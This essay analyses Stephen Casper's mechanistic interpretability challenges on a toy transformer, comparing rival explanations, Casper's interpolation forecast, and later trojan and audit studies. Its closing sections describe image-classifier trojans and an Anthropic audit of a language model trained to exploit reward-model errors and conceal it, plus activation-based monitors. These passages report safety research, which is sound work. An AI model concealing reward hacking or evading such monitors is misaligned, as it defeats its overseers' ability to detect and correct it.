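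The argument is strongest for step 3 of the program, which gives each *x* a number that does not depend on *y*. Each *x* appeared in about 56 training pairs, enough for the network to learn roughly how a row behaves without any formula, and a list with one entry per *x* could store the result. Any other formula that gave the same 113 values would have produced the same labels, and therefore the same network. Someone who extracted those values perfectly would still have to guess that they came from the remainder of *x*^1.5 after division by 8.

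The case is less clear for the three inequalities, because each can also be written as an *x* term plus a *y* term. The condition in step 1, for example, is the same as 200√*y* − *x*² > 0. A network that had learned this inequality exactly could store it in the kind of lists that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, with the *y* entries following a square-root curve and the *x* entries a parabola. So the additive form of the filters does not rule out that the network learned the inequalities. Telling whether it did would require examining the shape of the lists, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reported only broad features, such as that low values of *y* lower the β filter and high values raise it. They did not report trying to fit curves to the entries. They also could not compare the network's behaviour on training and unseen pairs, which would have been a more direct check on memorisation.

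"Interpolation" also needs a qualification, because the network receives 64 and 65 as separate tokens and has no built-in information that they are neighbours. It had to learn any closeness it uses from the labels. In the filter account, it labels an unseen pair by adding an entry learned from other pairs with the same *x* to one learned from other pairs with the same *y*. This is a general procedure for combining what it has stored, but it is not the one Casper used to label the data.

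Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider their failure to recover the labeling program a loss for mechanistic interpretability. They argued that its aim is to find out what the network does, and that they had done this for most of the network's behaviour. They did not expect the original program to help them predict that behaviour better.

This last claim is wrong about the network's labels. Casper's program agrees with the network on 98.6% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for the two directions measured in the full model and 91.5% for the filters. The program would have added little in practice, because Casper's picture already showed the correct label for every pair. Like the rule for the image classifier, the program cannot predict any of the network's roughly 180 mistakes, and it does not predict how the label changes when someone alters the residual stream. The filter account does predict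 this change, at least for small alterations.

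## Whether the transformer was solved, and what Casper concluded

On 8 June 2023, Casper declared the transformer challenge solved, "just with an asterisk" because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained the network without finding its labeling function. He thought their analysis deserved the win and saw little room for improvement. He could still have withheld the win, and he noted that one of the main points of the challenge had been to show how hard the program is to recover. At the pair's request, the $1,500 for both challenges went to AI Safety Support. Casper had expected both puzzles to stand for longer, but he didn't think they had been too easy, since several other people who tried them had told him they were stuck.

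### From one network to a forecast

Casper thought the network labels a point by interpolating from nearby ones "rather than developing an interesting, coherent internal algorithm". He suspected that the field's habit of choosing convenient tasks had encouraged a belief that networks are fundamentally doing program induction. If networks mostly interpolate, researchers should not expect to find many algorithms like the one Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition.

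He therefore expected very limited progress from attempts to thoroughly understand realistic models on tasks not chosen for convenience. He also became less hopeful about microscope AI, the idea of training a model on a subject and then studying its internals to learn about that subject. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn understood most of what the transformer did but still did not learn the rule behind its data.

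One toy network can refute the claim that a network which performs well must contain the program behind its labels, but it cannot show how often networks lack that program. The modular-addition network took the same pairs of numbers as input yet learned a compact algorithm, probably because its labels were different. A network can add by rotating around a circle, but training gives it little pressure to compute the remainder of *x*^1.5 after division by 8 when a table of 113 entries gives the same values. The forecast therefore depends on which of the two problems realistic tasks resemble, and neither network can show which.

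As wider support, Casper pointed to the difficulty of mechanistic interpretability, but researchers could also struggle because networks contain algorithms that their tools are too weak to find. He also cited neural tangent kernel theory, which shows that extremely wide networks, under certain conditions, label a new input according to its similarity to the training examples. Those conditions keep the weights close to their starting values, so the network barely learns new internal features. The modular-addition network did learn new features, including its circular representation of numbers, so the theory does not describe every trained network.

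### Six patterns and their cutoffs

Rick Goldstein disputed Casper's premise in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, which took him about a month of focused work in 2023. He argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. Casper had already published the program, and Goldstein drew its three boundaries over his plots of the network's neurons. His explanation therefore cannot show that anyone could have recovered the program from the network, but it can show that the network is more orderly than Casper thought.

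Goldstein noticed that every row of the label picture, meaning all the pairs with a given *x*, follows one of six patterns. A row can be all 0s or all 1s, change once (0–1 or 1–0), or change twice (0–1–0 or 1–0–1). Anyone who knows a row's pattern and the cutoffs where its label changes can label every pair in it. For example, row 46 is all 1s, and row 40 changes from 0 to 1 at 64.5. Row 42 changes to 1 at 62.5 and back to 0 at 77.5, so the pair (42, 70) gets label 1.

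He claimed that the network approximates this procedure in its MLP. To see how each neuron votes, he multiplied its activation by its effect on the logit difference. Most of the influential neurons fell into four groups:

- neurons that push a whole row towards 1
- neurons that push the right-hand part of a row towards 1
- neurons that push the left-hand part towards 0
- neurons that push the right-hand part towards 0

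A smaller fifth group pushes the left-hand part towards 1. In a row like 42, neurons from the first group push towards 1 all the way across, but the two groups that push towards 0 outweigh them at either end. A neuron can create a cutoff at 77.5 by computing roughly *y* − 77.5, because it outputs zero whenever the result is negative.

Goldstein then picked one neuron from each of the four groups, removed the contributions of the other 1,020 and of the residual stream, and added up the four that remained. The total gave the same label as the full model on 98.7% of pairs. This is impressive for so few neurons, but he chose them deliberately, out of about 46 billion possible sets of four. He also found that rows with two changes looked "quite a mess" with only these four. Because the four activations came from the full network, the figure doesn't show how the neurons get their values from *x*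 and *y*. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's 97.4%, which they measured in the full model, has the same limitation.

### Why the mistakes lie near the curves

Casper's one open question was why the network had learned the irregular horizontal bars very well, even though they come from the strangest step of the program, and seemed to make mistakes only near curved boundaries.

Goldstein found that the network never makes a mistake in a row of one colour, makes some in rows that change once, and tends to make more in rows that change twice. A row of one colour requires only *x*, while the others also require *y*. So he tested how much information about each number reaches the third position, where the network gives its answer, by training a linear classifier to recover the two numbers from the residual stream after attention. It recovered *x* every time but *y* only 78% of the time.

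He concluded that attention passes on *x* in full but only a noisy version of *y*. The network can then identify which pattern a row follows, but not always which side of a cutoff a nearby *y* is on. The mistakes appear beside cutoffs because those are the only places where a small error in *y* changes the label.

His study of attention points the same way. Judging by position alone, seven of the eight heads favour *x* over *y*. The exception is head 2, counting from 0. Goldstein also fixed the attention weights at their averages, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had, but let selected heads vary as usual:

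| Heads that still vary | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Any one head other than 2 or 4 | 92.9–93.3% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had suspected that the changing weights merely act as noise. Nearly all of the change that matters occurs in two heads, and restoring the changing weights in those heads made the colours within rows smoother, so the changes probably do help the network use *y*. This is not conclusive, because a network that had memorised the effects of noisy attention would also do worse without the noise in the heads where it was largest.

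Some mistakes near cutoffs would occur even if the network represented *y* exactly. If Casper drew the training pairs at random, then on each side of a cutoff an average of one unseen pair separates it from the nearest training pair. The training labels in that row cannot determine exactly where in the gap the label changes. A row of one colour has no cutoff, and its roughly 56 training pairs all have the same label.

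Neither explanation fully answers Casper's question, because the program's straight diagonal boundary also depends on *y* and should cause mistakes too. Goldstein observed that the network's boundary looks more like a vertical line along part of the curve *y*² = 600√*x*. The network seems to use nearly the same cutoff for neighbouring rows there, although the correct cutoff shifts slightly from row to row. That would cause mistakes along the curve, but he judged this by eye and did not establish why the network does it.

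### A transformer with hand-set weights

Before publishing this explanation, Goldstein had spent a hackathon in July 2023 checking whether a transformer could run such an algorithm. He set the weights of a small transformer by hand. It stores 26 numbers for each *x*, including any cutoffs for its row and placeholders that have no effect. It stores each *y* as its own value. One attention head copies the numbers for *x* to the third position, and another copies *y*. The MLP has 24 neurons that compare *y* with a cutoff and two that handle rows of one colour. For row 40, one neuron computes *y* − 64.5, so it is active when *y* is 65 or more. The transformer gives the same label as Casper's program on every pair.

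His original hypothesis did not quite achieve this. He had to give votes for stretches of a row that run to the edge of the picture 100 times as much weight as votes for stretches that end at another boundary. He added this rule to match the labels, not because he had seen it in the trained network.

The construction proves that a one-layer transformer can run the algorithm, but it does not show that Casper's network does, because many sets of weights produce the same labels. Goldstein also calculated the cutoffs from the published program, whereas the trained network learned from examples and still makes about 180 mistakes.

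When he applied the straight-cut test to his own network, it matched only 75.5% of the labels, compared with 85.2% for the trained network. This left him slightly less confident in his hypothesis. He then rewired his network so that every neuron subtracts *y* from a cutoff, and the match rose to 84.0%. The closer match is weak evidence, because he made the change after seeing the gap, and very different networks could have similar scores. He also added random noise to *y* in his own network and found that its mistakes, like the trained network's, appeared near the boundaries. But almost any mechanism that relies on cutoffs would make mistakes there if *y* were noisy.

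### How far the two explanations conflict

Goldstein at first thought Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution might be mostly wrong. He pointed out that if his explanation was right and theirs was wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to catch the error.

The explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different stages of the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described two filters in the residual stream and said that the MLP combines them with an AND. Goldstein described the neurons inside the MLP. One way to build an AND is to vote for 1 across a whole row and let a vote for 0 from either end overrule it, since the label is then 1 only where neither vote for 0 applies.

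The filters can also be read as cutoffs, because in any row a rising filter and a falling one leave 1s between the points where they cross their thresholds. Moving a crossing off the edge of the picture, or moving the two past each other, produces other patterns. The filters can produce every pattern except 1–0–1. Nine rows follow that pattern in Casper's program, and the best choice of crossings would mislabel 41 pairs in them, about 0.3% of all pairs. Goldstein's neurons that push the right-hand part of a row towards 1 could produce the missing pattern. The two descriptions therefore imply almost the same labels, so it is hard to distinguish them using overall agreement figures.

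This also means that causal scrubbing did not fail in the way Goldstein suspected. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested only the path from the residual stream to the label, and any set of neurons that implements an AND should pass that test.

They still disagree about what attention contributes and whether the network learned anything like the program's inequalities. The second question depends on the lists of values that the network stores for *x* and *y*, whose shape Goldstein examined for individual neurons. For one neuron that pushes the right-hand part of a row towards 0, both lists roughly increase across the relevant rows. When he added the *x* and *y* entries for each pair along the diagonal *x* + *y* = 133, the totals were flatter than the *x* entries alone. He found a similar but rougher pattern along the curve *x*² = 200√*y*, and wondered whether he was overfitting.

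Flat totals would appear whether the network had learned the inequality or memorised a cutoff for each row, because a neuron that switches on at the right place in every row must have roughly the same total at each of those places. Goldstein thought longer training might produce smoother lists that reconstruct the inequalities, but he did not test this.

Casper replied that the solution was impressive and made a compelling case for the structure. He thought it came a little closer to answering his question about the boundaries, and he found the differences between the two accounts an interesting case study. Although the challenge was over, he offered to donate $500 to a charity of Goldstein's choice.

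In the same discussion, Goldstein suggested that interpolation is compatible with a coherent algorithm. The network might have learned the row patterns as an algorithm and used interpolation to find approximate cutoffs. This fits the evidence better than treating the network as purely a program or purely a memory. It also means Casper went too far when he said the network had not developed a coherent algorithm.

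His narrower point survives, because neither explanation contains *x*^1.5 or a division by 8.

### Toy problems and later tests

Casper called both challenges "completely toy" and wanted future ones to be more realistic. He hoped for benchmarks like those that had driven progress in computer vision and language. He described three ways to evaluate an interpretability tool: using it to predict how a system will handle interesting inputs, to control the system by editing its parameters, or to replace the system with a simpler, reverse-engineered one. EIS VII belongs to the last category. Replacement is the most difficult of the three if networks interpolate, because there may be no simple replacement to find, while prediction and editing can succeed with partial understanding.

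A commenter thought Casper was too hard on toy problems. The commenter argued that more people can work on them, that they take fewer resources to repeat, and that they let researchers study one difficulty at a time. They also suit immature methods that don't yet justify large investments, and researchers can discard whatever fails to scale. Casper answered that toy problems, along with cherry-picked tasks and a lack of scalability, had helped make the field unproductive. But his own challenge supports the commenter, because Goldstein could re-examine the whole network on a laptop and compare his explanation with an earlier one, which would be far harder with a large model.

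Casper's next competition, announced that September, used a network that classifies ordinary photographs. It contained 16 trojans, such as one in which a fork in the picture triggered the label "cicada". Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One task was to produce images or captions that help people pick the trigger from eight options. One entry beat the best earlier method, which had a success rate of 49%. The other task was to find the triggers of four secret trojans, given the label that each one produced. Two of the five entries found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

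Both of those entries used a trojan-free network for comparison, which an engineer may not have for a real system. Triggers based on visual style, such as making a whole image look like jellybeans, remained hard to identify. Casper and colleagues concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a similar test on a language model. Researchers trained the model to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the language model. Only the three teams with access to the training data succeeded.

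The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It found the revealing training documents using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into more interpretable features. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the documents with the same query worked equally well. In another case, the autoencoder features pointed to why the model had added chocolate to an omelette recipe, which the search failed to do. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single game with four teams.

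In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and used them in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They work from a model's activations rather than its training documents, so they could in principle help a team like the one that failed.

Casper was still critical of this line of research in 2024. In *EIS XIII*, he wrote that a new Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders had brilliant experiments but fell short of his expectations. In comments posted as scasper, he objected that the paper demonstrated model editing on convenient examples and did not compare its method with other editing methods. The titles of his later posts were more hopeful. He asked in *EIS XIV* whether mechanistic interpretability was about to be practically useful, and announced in *EIS XV* a new proof of concept for useful interpretability.

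His 2023 forecast about thorough understanding has held up fairly well. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between researchers who want a full, bottom-up understanding of networks and those who prefer to work on measurable safety tasks. Nanda, whose modular-addition work had been the model for the transformer challenge, made the case for the second approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. The team was finding it easier to translate activations into text. Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools in production, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

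This supports Casper's prediction more than his reason for it. Researchers could fail to fully explain a large model either because it interpolates or because it contains many real algorithms too entangled to separate.
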